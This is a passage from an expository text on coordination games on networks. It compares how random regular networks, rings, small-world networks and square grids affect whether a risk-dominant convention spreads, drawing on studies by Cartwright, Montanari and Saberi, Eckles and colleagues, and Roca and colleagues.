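In a random regular network, every player has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. With four neighbours each, such a network contains only four or five triangles on average, whether it has 1,000 players or a million. For 1,000 players, the clustering coefficient is about 0.002, compared with 0.5 on the ring with k = 4. The game is the same, and a player still needs two R neighbours to prefer R, so any difference in outcome between the two networks comes from how the links are arranged.

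### Why a small cluster dies out

A large random network looks like a tree around most players. A player has four neighbours, who have twelve further neighbours between them, and those twelve have 36 more. There are no other links among these people for several steps out. Suppose one player and their four neighbours play R while everyone else plays P, and all players then revise their choices simultaneously each period.

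| Period | Centre | Four neighbours | Twelve players two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | R | P |
| 1 | R | P | P |
| 2 | P | P | P |

Each of the four neighbours has one R neighbour (the centre) and three P neighbours, so it returns to P. The twelve players two steps away also have one R neighbour each and stay on P. The centre then has no R neighbours left and switches to P too. If the twelve had also started on R, all 17 R players would have switched to P in three periods.

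Clusters of any other shape also disappear. A connected group of m players on a tree has m − 1 links inside it, so its members have an average of 2(m − 1)/m neighbours in the group, which is less than two. At least one member therefore has fewer than two R neighbours and prefers P. After that player switches, the same is true of the remaining R players, and this continues until nobody plays R.

A cluster of R players can last if it contains a closed loop, because everyone on the loop has two R neighbours. But it may not grow. Unlike a block on the ring, a triangle in a random network usually has no outside neighbour linked to two of its members. The three members stay on R, and their outside neighbours, each linked to only one R player, stay on P, so the network remains in a mixed state.

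Short loops are also rare. A large random network in which each player has four neighbours contains, on average, about 39 loops of five or fewer players, whatever its size. These loops include at most about 175 players, which is 18 per cent of a population of 1,000 but less than 0.02 per cent of a population of a million.

Cartwright (2004) proved a general result of this kind in *The stability of conventions*. Suppose qk is greater than 1, so one R neighbour is not enough to make a player switch. Then, for a cluster of any fixed size, the probability that the population returns to the P convention approaches 1 as the population grows. In the running game, the condition holds whenever players have at least four neighbours.

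R fails to spread even if the first R players never reconsider. Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, calculated that the highest threshold q at which a few permanent adopters can start a large cascade is 1/k in a random network where everyone has k neighbours. With k = 4 this is 1/4, below the threshold of 1/3 in the running game, so if a vanishingly small share of the population is chosen at random to adopt R, only a vanishingly small share will convert. On the ring with k = 4, R can spread at any threshold up to one half. Lelarge also showed that a randomly chosen network is almost certain to be among the least susceptible to such cascades of all networks in which everyone has k neighbours.

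Players may have different thresholds, and one with a low threshold might switch after seeing a single R neighbour. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, examined how much this helps R spread. A player who has just switched to R has three other neighbours, so R can spread from a few players if more than a third of all players need only one R neighbour. If thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, R can spread when the average threshold is below about 0.3. With an average of one third, about 20 per cent of players need only one R neighbour. Each new R player then converts about 0.6 others on average, so the chain dies out.

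### Links that leave a group

These results assume an initial cluster followed by best responses with no further mistakes. If mistakes continue, R might still advance through a series of them. Montanari and Saberi analysed this case for players who revise one at a time under logit noise.

Their analysis depends on the number of links that leave a group. Suppose a group of m players switches to R while everyone else stays on P. If everyone has four neighbours and L links leave the group, then (4m − L)/2 links lie inside it. In the score that governs long-run play under logit noise, each inside link rises from 1 to 2 and each leaving link falls from 1 to 0, so the total changes by

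(4m − L)/2 − L = 2m − 1.5L.

On a tree-like patch, a connected group of m players has 2m + 2 links leaving it. Switching the group to R therefore lowers the score by m + 3, so larger groups lower it more. On the ring with k = 4, a block of m players has only six links leaving it when m is at least 3. Switching the block to R changes the score by 2m − 9, which is positive when m is at least 5.

A population moving from P to R has to pass through patterns with a lower score than the one it started from. Montanari and Saberi proved that, when noise is low, the waiting time is approximately exp(βL). Here β measures how closely players follow the best response, and L is the largest loss of score that the population cannot avoid on the way, starting from the pattern that makes the wait longest.

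Montanari and Saberi express this loss in terms of the network by listing the players in the order in which they switch to R. After each switch, they count the links between R and P players and subtract a fixed amount, here 4/3, for each R player. The highest value reached measures how difficult that order is, and the lowest of these highest values over all orders is called the tilted cutwidth. A second measure, the tilted cut, describes the worst bottleneck that every route must cross. The two measures agree for the slowest part of the network. Montanari and Saberi also proved that at least one of the easiest routes never requires a player to switch back from R to P.

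The waiting time therefore depends on how fast the number of links leaving a group grows with the group's size, which mathematicians call an isoperimetric property. If people have links only to others nearby in a space with few dimensions, such as a line or a plane, a large compact group has few leaving links for its size. Once R has taken over a group of a certain size, further growth raises the score. Neither that threshold nor the unavoidable loss depends on the population size.

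In a random network where everyone has k neighbours, a small connected group has almost k − 2 links to outsiders per member. In the running game, the fixed amount subtracted for each member is k/3, which is less than k − 2 whenever k is at least 4. The unavoidable loss then grows in proportion to the population, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the population. The condition on k is the same as Cartwright's requirement that qk exceed 1.

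Montanari and Saberi also considered grids with extra links added at random. If the extra links often join distant players and R's advantage is small enough, the wait again grows exponentially. If the chance of an extra link falls steeply with distance, R spreads much as it would on the grid, but small, highly connected regions can delay the last stage of its spread. In that case the unavoidable loss grows at least in proportion to log N / log log N, where N is the number of players.

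### What clustering changes

Clustering affects this calculation because links between members of a group don't lead outside it. Suppose each player belongs to two triangles, and the triangles that share a member are chosen at random. Each player still has four neighbours, and the links still join distant parts of the population, but two of the six pairs of a player's neighbours are now linked, so C = 1/3.

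On this network, R can grow one triangle at a time. If someone next to an R group chooses R by mistake, the score falls by 1. The third member of that triangle then has two R neighbours and switches as a best response, which raises the score by 2. The largest loss on the way from P to R is 5, however many players there are. The ring with k = 4 has the same largest loss, although R spreads there without further mistakes once a block has started to grow.

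The table compares groups in four networks where everyone has four neighbours.

| Network | C | Links leaving a group of m players | Change in score if the group switches to R | Smallest group of this shape that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, tree-like patch | almost 0 | 2m + 2 | −(m + 3) | none |
| Triangles joined at random | 1/3 | m + 3 | (m − 9)/2 | 11 players |
| Ring, one block | 1/2 | 6 | 2m − 9 | 5 players |
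| Square grid, square block | 0 | 4√m | 2m − 6√m | 16 players |

Replacing the tree-like links with triangles removes the barrier that grows with the population and leaves the network just as random in other respects. The square grid shows that clustering is only one way to reduce the number of links leaving a group, and the theorem applies whichever way is used.

### How long the first convention can last

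Under logit noise, R wins in the limit on all four networks. In a large random network, however, a population that starts on P may keep it far longer than anyone would observe. The theorem shows how the wait grows with population size, but not how many years it would last for, say, 1,000 people.

With uniform mutations, counting mixed links, those between a P player and an R player, gives a lower bound on how many players must mutate. Best responses never increase the number of mixed links. A P player switches to R only if it has at least two R neighbours, so it had at least two mixed links before switching and has at most two afterwards. An R player returns to P only if it has at most one R neighbour, so it has at most one mixed link afterwards. Only mutations can increase the number of mixed links, by at most four each.

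If players revise one at a time, a population moving from P to R must at some point be split evenly between the two. In a large random network where each player has four neighbours, at least 0.22N links run between the two halves, however the population is divided. Leaving P therefore takes at least 0.055N mutations in total, even if they occur in the best places. That is about 55 mutations for 1,000 players and 550 for 10,000. On the ring, two mutations are enough for a population of any size.

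This bound does not determine the wait, because mutations can accumulate while the population stays in mixed states. Montanari and Saberi proved that the wait is exponential under uniform mutations too, but only if small groups have very many different neighbours. Networks in which each node has four neighbours cannot meet that condition.

Whether P persists also depends on the amount of noise. Suppose that a player who revises sees four people drawn afresh from a very large population that starts on P. With uniform mutations at a rate of 1 per cent, the share of R players settles at about 1.1 per cent, and R takes over only if the rate is above about 5.5 per cent. Under logit noise, where each mistake makes further ones more likely, R takes over once people in the P convention make mistakes more than about 0.4 per cent of the time. These figures only approximate a fixed network, where the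 same people keep meeting. They suggest that P can persist in a large random network when mistakes are rare, and that mistakes must be much rarer if they respond to payoffs.

### Starting from a mixture

A population may also begin without a convention. Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, simulated random regular networks whose players each started on either action with equal probability. The players revised one at a time, in random order, and made no mistakes. Most simulations had 1,000 players, each with between eight and 999 neighbours, and some had 10,000 players. Under best response, the population reached the risk-dominant convention across the whole range of coordination games they tested, including games like the running example. The number of neighbours did not change which action won. In the games they timed, reaching the convention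 took about seven to twelve revisions per player.

If each player has four neighbours who are equally likely to play P or R, at least two of them play R with probability 11/16. Two are enough to make R the best response, so about 69 per cent of players are on R after everyone has revised once. The share keeps rising and R wins quickly, although a population that begins in the P convention may stay there almost indefinitely.

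Raducha and San Miguel also derived a simple rule for other starting shares. Assuming that each player's neighbours reflect the population exactly, P wins the running game only if more than two thirds of players start on it. When players have few neighbours, chance differences between neighbourhoods also matter. If each player again sees four people drawn afresh, R wins if about 23 per cent of players start on it, so P needs about 77 per cent.

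The result depends on how players revise. In other simulations, players copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than they had. Populations could then reach P even when R was risk-dominant, but the range of games in which this happened shrank as the number of neighbours grew, and it disappeared in a complete network. On a ring, by contrast, these imitators need more neighbours to reach the payoff-dominant convention.

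For best response on a fixed network, we can calculate how many R players are needed if they never go back. Consider a player's neighbour who is still on P. That neighbour has three other neighbours and switches once two of them play R. Let s be the share of players who start on R and h the probability that the neighbour eventually plays R. Then

h = s + (1 − s)(3h² − 2h³).

If s is greater than 1/9, the only solution is h = 1 and R reaches everyone. If s is smaller, the process stops at a lower solution and many players stay on P. In the running game, the first R players can also return to P, so R cannot spread further than this. A population with less than 11 per cent on R at random positions will therefore not reach the R convention by best response alone.

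Starting the R players in a single cluster does not make it easier for R to spread. Cartwright simulated random networks with ten neighbours on average and a threshold of 0.35, so a typical player needed four R neighbours before choosing R. The cluster had to contain about 269 of 1,000 players, 532 of 2,000 or 799 of 3,000 before R reliably spread to more than half of the population.

Dall'Asta studied random starting positions in networks of up to 50,000 players, using simulations and methods from statistical physics. In one set of runs, everyone had four neighbours and switched to R when at least two of them played it, as in the running game, but the payoffs were different and R was also the payoff-dominant action. Everyone switched to R if its starting share was above a critical value, while below that value the population stopped at a mixed state in which a minority played R.

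The number of such mixed states grows exponentially with the population. In each, every R player has at least two R neighbours and every P player has at most one. These states exist for R shares from zero up to a certain level, but Dall'Asta found none between that level and the full R convention, which explains why the outcome jumps instead of rising smoothly. In networks where each player had three neighbours and again needed two on R, stable states existed at every share of R.

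Dall'Asta also simulated players with a longer memory, who responded to how often each neighbour had chosen each action in the past. When few players started with R, the population could still become stuck near P, and giving more weight to initial beliefs made this more likely.

The effect of adding neighbours depends on whether the number of R neighbours each player needs also rises. With a threshold of 0.3, populations with ten neighbours per player on average needed a larger starting share of R than populations with six. But when Dall'Asta lowered the threshold to 0.18 for the networks with ten neighbours, so that a typical player in either network needed about two R neighbours, populations left the mixed states more easily in the denser network.

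In another set of simulations, the payoff-dominant and risk-dominant actions differed, as they do in the running game. A player chose P only if at least 55 per cent of neighbours did. When few players started on P, every response rule Dall'Asta tried led quickly to R. P could win only if at least about half the players started on it. Adding neighbours hardly changed the starting share that P needed but made mixed outcomes less common.

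Dall'Asta also varied clustering more directly, in random networks of 1,000 players with about four neighbours on average and a threshold of 0.3. As C rose from 0 to 0.01 and then 0.055, the range of mixed states with few R players narrowed, and populations reached the R convention more easily. Dall'Asta attributes this to R players in triangles, who can more easily get their neighbours to adopt R. R was again both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, so clustering helped these populations reach the better convention. In the running game, where people respond to their neighbours in the same way, the same effect would make it easier for populations to lose the better convention.

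## Small-world networks, where clustering and distance come apart

R can spread from a few players around a ring of overlapping neighbourhoods, which has high clustering and long paths. In a large random network, which has almost no clustering and short paths, a small cluster of R players usually dies out. Because these networks differ in both clustering and distance, comparing them cannot show which property matters. A small-world network has high clustering and short paths, so it can be used to test the two effects separately.

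Cartwright took up the question in *Contagion and the Emergence of Convention in Small Worlds*. Stephen Morris had shown that R can spread from a small group if the number of people within *k* steps of a player grows slowly with *k*. Such networks have long paths, but most are also highly clustered, so either property could have explained the result.

### Rewiring a ring

A ring of 1,000 players, each linked to the ten nearest, has 5,000 links. Watts and Strogatz's procedure goes through the links one at a time and, with probability β, moves one end of the link to a player chosen at random. (This β is unrelated to the β of logit noise.) The ring is unchanged at β = 0, while at β = 1 every link moves and the result is close to a random network.

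Paths shorten first, because a single long link is a shortcut for everyone who lives near either end of it. Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, found that a fixed number of rewired links halves the average path length, however large the ring. Clustering falls more slowly. A triangle survives if all three of its links stay in place, which happens with probability (1 − β)³, so the clustering coefficient is approximately

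C(β) = C(0)(1 − β)³.

At β = 0.01, about 50 of the 5,000 links move, and C falls only from 0.667 to 0.647. At β = 0.1, about 500 links move, and the formula gives a clustering coefficient of 0.486. Cartwright measured 0.49 in simulated networks. Their average path length was 4.4, compared with 50 on the ring.

The average path has therefore lost most of its length by β = 0.1, and clustering has fallen by about a quarter. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, C drops to 0.009 while the average path shortens only from 4.4 to 3.3.

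### Planting a cluster of R players

Cartwright calls the two actions G and B, and G corresponds to R. In the paper's example G is also payoff-dominant, whereas R is the worse convention in the running game. The results still apply to the running game because the simulated players respond only to the share of their neighbours playing each action.

Each run started with everyone playing P except a cluster of R players around one randomly chosen person. In each later period, all players chose simultaneously, playing R if at least a share q of their neighbours had played it in the previous period. Cartwright counted R as having taken over once more than half the population played it.

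The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which a cluster of 11 took over. At thresholds of 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, R is a best response for a player with ten neighbours if at least two, three, four or five of them, respectively, play R.

| β | C | Average path length | q = 0.15 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.35 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 4.4 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 |
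| 1 | 0.009 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.25, R took over in every run on the ring and in the small world, but in no run on the random network. Paths in the small world are nearly as short as in the random network, so R does not need long paths to spread. Cartwright concluded that clustering is the main cause.

The simulations rule out distance as the explanation more firmly than they establish clustering, because rewiring a ring changes both clustering and the number of links leading out of a group, and the simulations cannot separate the two. Montanari and Saberi found the number of outgoing links to be decisive under logit noise. At β = 0.1, each player has about one rewired link, so a block of m neighbouring players has roughly m + 27 links to outsiders. A tree-like group of m players in a random network where everyone has ten neighbours has 8m + 2.

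The running game with ten neighbours matches the column for q = 0.35, since a player needs four R neighbours. At β = 0.1, the P convention survived a cluster of 11 in 93 per cent of runs. With less rewiring, however, smaller clusters were enough for R to take over. Cartwright measured the required size by enlarging the cluster until R took over in ten runs out of ten, then averaging the result over many networks.

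| β | q = 0.25, 1,000 players | q = 0.25, 3,000 players | q = 0.35, 1,000 players | q = 0.35, 3,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.072 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 43.8 | 76 |
| 0.268 | 15.9 | 36 | 208 | 602 |
| 1 | 104 | 284 | 269 | 799 |

On the random networks in the bottom row, the required cluster size grows almost in proportion to the population. In the top row, it does not depend on the population, just as on the ring. Cartwright conjectured that a small cluster is always enough when the amount of rewiring is below a critical level. In the simulations, this level was higher when q was lower.

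### Where a missing link stops R

On the ring where each player has ten neighbours, the player just outside a block of R players has five neighbours inside it. If three are enough, this player switches to R even when rewiring has removed two of those links. If the player needs all five, one missing link can stop R from spreading.

This is why the effect of clustering fails as q approaches one half. At q = 0.45, a cluster of about nine players was enough when β = 0.0001, where most networks have at most one rewired link. The cluster had to contain 180 players at β = 0.0014, with about seven of the 5,000 links rewired, and 359 at β = 0.019.

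Cartwright tested thresholds approaching one half in smaller steps, using networks of 3,000 players with 40 neighbours each, again at β = 0.019. When players needed 17 or 18 of their 40 neighbours to play R before switching to it, clusters of 25 to 27 players took over. When they needed 19, the cluster had to contain about 660 players, and when they needed 20, about 1,600. The small worlds that Montanari and Saberi identified as slow are also slow only when R has a small advantage.

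The spread of R depends on the share of neighbours who must play R before a player switches to it, after rounding up to whole people. Cartwright conjectured that small worlds behave like the ring when this share is below 0.4. In the running game the threshold q is one third, so a player with ten neighbours needs four of them to play R, a share of exactly 0.4, while a player with four neighbours needs two, a share of one half. With four neighbours there is no spare link, so a single rewired link can stop R from spreading.

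When the borders between the two actions stop moving, both actions stay in use. At thresholds below 0.45, everyone ended on R in more than 99 per cent of the runs whose final state Cartwright examined. At a threshold of one half, mixed states were rare near β = 0 and β = 1 but common in small worlds. Among the runs at β of about 0.01 in which R passed the halfway mark, more than half left over a fifth of the population on P permanently.

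### What the planted clusters leave out

Cartwright placed every cluster directly and did not model the mutations that might produce one. The simulations therefore show how large a cluster would have to arise by chance for the population to change convention, but not which convention is stochastically stable or how long a population would wait before changing.

In a ring of 1,000 players with ten neighbours each, where one choice in 100 is a mutation, some player and four of that player's neighbours would all mutate in the same period at most about once in 50,000 periods. There are at most 210,000 such groups of five, and each has a one in ten billion chance of mutating together in a given period. Mutations spread over several periods could start a change sooner. A cluster of 104, the size required on the random network at q = 0.25, would practically never appear.

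The planted cluster is also the only source of deviations, so after the first period nobody in these simulations chooses R with too few R neighbours. This assumption greatly affects the value of long links.

### Occasional adoption below the threshold

Sociologists call a behaviour a complex contagion if people adopt it only after several of their contacts have. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that random long links can hinder the spread of such behaviour, because a long link usually connects a person to only one adopter. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, showed that long links can instead speed up its spread if people have a small chance of adopting after seeing one adopter.

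Eckles and colleagues started with the ring in which everyone has four neighbours, and a player adopts R once two neighbours have adopted it. The comparison network keeps the links between adjacent players and replaces the rest with random links, so players still have four neighbours on average. R cannot take over this network if players follow the threshold strictly, because the next player along the ring usually has only one R neighbour. The researchers therefore let a player with one R neighbour adopt R with a small probability λ in each period. Players who have adopted R keep it.

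R now spreads slowly along the ring, gaining one player at each end of the block every 1/λ periods on average. As the block grows, its random links reach more outsiders. In a population of n players, about 2m²/n outsiders have two random links into a block of m members. With 1,000 players, this number reaches one when the block has about 22 members. The outsider with two such links adopts R as a best response and starts a second block elsewhere on the ring. Both blocks then grow, and together they reach outsiders at an increasing rate.

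On the original ring, R needs at least n/4 periods to reach everyone, whatever the value of λ. Eckles and colleagues proved that in the comparison network R needs at most on the order of √n/λ periods, ignoring a factor that grows extremely slowly with n. In large populations, random links therefore make R spread faster if λ is well above 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million players. If players need three adopters instead of two, λ must be well above n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million players. In simulations with 1,000 players and a threshold of two, R spread faster in the comparison network once λ exceeded 0.0074.

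If the number of rewired links is small compared with √n, hardly any outsider has two long links into the block, so each missing short link only adds a gap that R takes about 1/λ periods to cross. The first few rewired links therefore slow R down, and further rewiring speeds it up only if λ is large enough.

The result also requires that players rarely reverse their choices. Eckles and colleagues proved it for a chance of reversal far below 1/√n per period, and they state that clustering keeps its advantage when players can reverse freely. R must occupy a long stretch of the ring before its random links become useful, and reversals at the ends of that stretch break it up.

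Under best response, people can switch back freely, so small blocks of R in the comparison network tend to shrink from their ends. Such blocks also shrank in the population that Ellison and colleagues studied, where each person had two adjacent contacts and two random ones. The proof that R takes over quickly in that population required a mutation rate above 6.5 per cent, far more than the 0.74 per cent that was enough in the simulations with permanent adoption. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* (2023) likewise reports that behaviour reaches fewer people on random networks when people switch back to what they did before.

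The argument for long links therefore applies best to conventions that are hard to abandon. Eckles and colleagues give purchases as an example. Someone who has bought a machine that works with only one standard may keep it even if most neighbours use another, whereas someone who tries an unfamiliar greeting can drop it the next day.

For lasting choices, simulations on real networks suggest that random links speed up adoption. The simulations used village networks from China, India and Uganda and Facebook networks from American colleges. Players normally adopted only after seeing two adopters, but had a 5 per cent probability of adopting after seeing one. Randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the links shortened the average time to reach 90 per cent of the population in all five sets of networks. Adding random links also sped up adoption more than adding links between people who already had a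 common neighbour. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 per cent more links at random had a larger effect than adding 25 per cent more links that closed triangles.

Much of this dispute depends on the probability of adopting after one contact. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) varied both this probability and the probability of adopting after several contacts, and compared rings with random networks of the same degree. Adoption was again permanent, but adopters influenced others only for a limited time. The ring reached at least 5 per cent more of the population in at most 22 per cent of the combinations. In those combinations, adoption was at least 1.9 times as likely after several contacts as after one. Wan and colleagues say empirical studies rarely find a ratio much higher than that.

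When adopters stayed influential throughout, clustering helped only if the probability of adopting after one contact was close to zero. A population meets this condition as uniform mutations become rare, because a player with too few R neighbours then almost never chooses R. Clustering therefore has an advantage in the vanishing-mutation limit that it may not have in everyday behaviour.

### Starting a change and spreading it

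Separating the start of a change from its later spread makes the results of Cartwright and of Eckles and colleagues fit together better. *Speed vs Resilience in Contagion* (Koh and Morris, 2022) analyses both stages for players on an infinite line who give less weight to more distant contacts and strictly follow the threshold.

Let G(x) be the share of a player's total weight that falls on contacts within distance x on one side. As x grows, G(x) approaches one half, because the other half of the weight lies on the other side. A player just outside an R block of length m gives it a weight of G(m), so the block grows only if

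G(m) > q.

Nearby contacts therefore decide how large a block has to be at the start. Once the block is very long, a player at distance d from its edge gives it a weight of ½ − G(d), and switches if this is at least q. The edge then advances in each period by the distance d at which

½ − G(d) = q.

When players give more weight to distant contacts, R needs a longer first block to start spreading, but it then spreads faster. For example, if the weights follow a bell curve and q is one third, the first block must be longer than 0.97 standard deviations, and each edge eventually advances by 0.43 standard deviations per period. If the curve becomes twice as wide, both distances double.

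Koh and Morris found a partial way round this trade-off. If the threshold is low, shifting weight from middle distances to both very near and very distant contacts can make R easier to start and faster to spread. Contacts at middle distances protect a population from R because they contribute little to either starting or spreading it.

In Cartwright's small worlds, R could also spread quickly from a small cluster. On the ring with q = 0.25, R advances by three players at each end per period, so it takes 50 periods to grow from 500 players to 800. At β = 0.1 it took 11 periods, and a cluster of 11 players was still enough to start the change. R spread this quickly only near the random end of the small-world range. At β = 0.019, the same growth took 49 periods. At q = 0.35 and β = 0.1, the few runs in which R took over needed 66 periods, compared with 75 on the ring.

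Short paths alone do little for speed when players need more than one R neighbour to switch. A shortcut then helps only if other R players are already within reach of its far end. In Cartwright's simulations, short paths did speed up the spread of R when a single R neighbour was enough to make a player switch. At q = 0.01, the time R took to grow from 500 players to 800 fell from 27 periods at β = 0.0001 to one period at β = 0.019.

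Cartwright starts timing when half of the population already plays R, which also favours long links, because from then on a random link leads to an R player at least half the time. Early in a change, nearly every random link leads to a P player. Koh and Morris point out that this is why evenly scattered long links do not speed up strict threshold behaviour in very large populations. Eckles and colleagues' players overcome this problem because they sometimes adopt R after one contact and then keep it, which gives the first block time to grow.

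### More equilibria or longer adjustment

A population may also begin with both actions in use, and it can then settle on either convention or in a stable mix of the two. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, counted the equilibria of networks with 30 players and an average of four neighbours. They counted every state in which no player wants to switch, including the two conventions and all stable mixed states.

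Their actions A and B give the same payoff when players match, so neither is payoff-dominant. The payoffs for a mismatch differ, which makes A the risk-dominant action, R. To vary clustering, they rewired a ring while keeping everyone at exactly four neighbours. They used thresholds of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49, but with four neighbours, each of these means that a player chooses R when at least two neighbours play it. The three sets of results therefore repeat the same test, and the response rule is the same as in the running game.

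Xia and colleagues found fewer equilibria as clustering rose. On the ring, the only equilibria are the two conventions. If a P player next to an R player does not want to switch, it can have no other R neighbour. The two players share two neighbours, who must then both play P. The R player therefore has at least three P neighbours and wants to switch, so no border between the actions can be stable.

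Rewiring removes some of these shared neighbours, so stable borders can form, for example around the isolated triangles of R players that can survive in a random network. The number of mixed states therefore rises as clustering falls.

The populations took longer to settle when clustering was high. Xia and colleagues started each player on A or B with equal probability and let one random player revise at a time. They measured time by the number of changes of action before the population reached an equilibrium, not the number of periods. In a clustered network, R tends to spread to everyone. With less clustering, the process can stop in a mixed state after fewer switches. Some players also switch twice, first from R to P because they have no R neighbours and later back to R when it reaches them.

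Xia and colleagues found that average path length predicts the time to settle as well as clustering does, including in networks where some players have many more neighbours than others. Unlike Cartwright's networks, theirs cannot be used to separate the effects of path length and clustering. With 30 players and four neighbours each, even the ring has an average path length of only about 4.1, so paths cannot be shortened much without also reducing clustering.

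Cartwright's study and the count agree on highly clustered networks. In both, players need half of their neighbours, and a few rewired links are enough to create stable borders that the ring does not allow. The results seem to conflict at first because Cartwright's mixed states were common in highly clustered small worlds and rare on random networks.

For the most random networks, the studies measure different things. Xia and colleagues counted every equilibrium, while Cartwright recorded the ones a population reached from a single planted cluster. A random network can have many mixed states that a population starting from one cluster almost never reaches, because R usually either dies out or takes over. Even in Xia and colleagues' simulations from random starting positions, the R convention was the most likely single outcome at both low and high clustering.

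Neither study allows continuing mutations, which can make a mixed state short-lived. Suppose players 1 to 10 on a ring with k = 4 play R and everyone beyond them plays P. Player 11's link to player 9 has been rewired to a distant P player. Players 11 and 12 now have only one R neighbour each, player 10, so the border does not move. If either of them mutates to R, the other has two R neighbours and wants to switch. If players revise one at a time, the probability is one half that the other switches before the mutant goes back to P, in which case R advances past the missing link. If each player revises once a day and one choice in 100 is a mutation, this takes at most about 100 days on average.

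## Square grids and the movement of borders between conventions

On a square grid, players stand in rows and columns and play those next to them. If each player has four neighbours (above, below, left and right), C is 0. Adding the four diagonal neighbours raises C to 0.43. When both actions are in use, they tend to occupy separate areas, and the outcome depends on which way the borders between these areas move.

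### Starting from a mixture

In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated best response without mutations on grids, random networks, small worlds, complete networks and networks in which a few players have very many neighbours. They covered a family of games by fixing two payoffs and varying the other two, S and T.

| Player's action | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
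|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | S |
| Defect | T | 0 |

This is a coordination game if S is below 0 and T is below 1, and cooperation is then payoff-dominant. A lone deviator loses 1 − T when everyone else cooperates and −S when everyone else defects, so cooperation is also risk-dominant if S > T − 1, while defection is risk-dominant if S < T − 1. Defection is risk-dominant in the running game. Subtracting 3 from each of its payoffs and halving the result gives S = −1 and T = 1/2, with cooperation as P and defection as R.

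When half of the players started on each action, the risk-dominant action won on every network, and the results were almost the same whether or not the network was clustered. As in Raducha and San Miguel's simulations of random networks, an even start gives most players enough R neighbours to choose R at their first revision. Neither running the simulations ten times as long nor letting players revise one at a time made a difference.

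The network mattered more when only a third of the players started by cooperating. In a complete network, cooperation then wins only if its threshold is below one third. On grids with four or six neighbours, it won whenever it was risk-dominant, which is true in twice as many games. Cooperation is both P and R in these games, so the grid helped populations reach the better convention. But if a third of the players start by defecting and defection is risk-dominant, the grid helps defection in the same way, and the population loses the better convention.

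Random networks and networks with a few very well-connected players showed a weaker version of the same effect, which Roca and colleagues could not fully explain. For random networks, chance differences between neighbourhoods may explain it. If a third of the population plays R, a player with eight random neighbours has a 53 per cent chance of having at least three on R and a 26 per cent chance of having at least four. R therefore gains ground if three such neighbours are enough to make a player choose R, and loses ground if four are needed. The limit is thus a threshold of 3/8, slightly above the 1/3 for a complete network.

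On grids with eight neighbours, unlike the other two, some runs from a one-third start stopped in a mixed state, with both actions permanently in use.

### Straight borders and kinks

To explain the mixed states, Roca and colleagues looked at how borders move. Suppose a straight vertical border separates cooperators on the left from defectors on the right, and everyone has eight neighbours. A defector beside the border has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones. Cooperating would pay 3 + 5S and defecting pays 3T, so this player switches if

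S > 3(T − 1)/5.

A cooperator beside the border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones. Cooperating pays 5 + 3S and defecting would pay 5T, so this player switches if

S < 5(T − 1)/3.

If S lies between these two values, no player beside the border wants to switch conventions, so the border freezes. A diagonal border gives the players beside it the same numbers of neighbours on each side, so it freezes under the same conditions.

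A kink is a place where the border steps sideways by one player. The defector and the cooperator at the corner of the step each have four cooperating neighbours and four defecting ones. The defector switches if 4 + 4S > 4T, which means S > T − 1, and the cooperator switches if S < T − 1. Cooperation is risk-dominant in the first case and defection in the second, so one of the two players always wants to switch to the risk-dominant action. The kink then moves one place along the border.

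In terms of the threshold q, R advances on its own across a straight border if q is below 3/8, because a player beside the border has 3/8 of their neighbours on the other side. If q is between 3/8 and 1/2, the border freezes. At a kink, half of a player's neighbours are on the other side, so R advances for any q below 1/2. The running game has q = 1/3, so on this grid even its straight borders move in favour of R.

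Roca and colleagues followed one run on a grid of 100 by 100 players, with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2. Cooperation is both P and R in this game, with a threshold of 3/7. Isolated cooperators soon disappeared, and only clusters with many cooperators survived. These clusters grew along sides that were flat except for a single kink. Other sides, especially diagonal ones, did not move until an advancing border reached them. Cooperation eventually took over the whole grid, but in other runs every border stopped moving before that could happen.

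When the researchers repeated the simulations on grids of different sizes, the share of runs that ended in a mixed state became negligible as the grid grew. They concluded that mixed states are an effect of small size, at least if neither action is very rare at the start. But they noted that real populations are finite, so these states could still occur in practice.

### How a single mutation restarts a border

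The simulations had no mutations, but the same counting of neighbours can be extended to include them. The following calculation goes beyond what Roca and colleagues did. If S = −0.8 and T = 0.4, defection is R, cooperation is P and the threshold is again 3/7. A player with eight neighbours then prefers R when at least four of them play it.

| Frozen border | One mutation | Two neighbours respond |
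|---|---|---|
| R R R P P P | R R R P P P | R R R P P P |
| R R R P P P | R R R P P P | R R R R P P |
| R R R P P P | R R R R P P | R R R R P P |
| R R R P P P | R R R P P P | R R R R P P |
| R R R P P P | R R R P P P | R R R P P P |

The mutant has only three R neighbours and wants to return to P. The players directly above and below the mutant had three R neighbours each and now have four, so both want to switch to R. If players revise one at a time in random order, one of these two moves before the mutant with probability 2/3. The mutant then has four R neighbours and stays on R. The new strip has a kink at each end, and both kinks travel along the border until the whole row plays R.

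If an R player beside the border mutates to P, the adjacent R players still have at least four R neighbours and stay on R. The mutant has five R neighbours, so it switches back to R. A single mutation can therefore move this border towards the P players but not towards the R players.

Suppose the border is 100 players long, each player revises once a day on average, and one choice in 100 is a mutation. A mutation then starts a new row about every day and a half. The resulting strip of R players grows by about one player per day at each end, while other strips start elsewhere along the border. After ten days, about half of the row plays R. The border therefore moves within weeks, although it would never move without mutations.

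### Grids with four, six and eight neighbours

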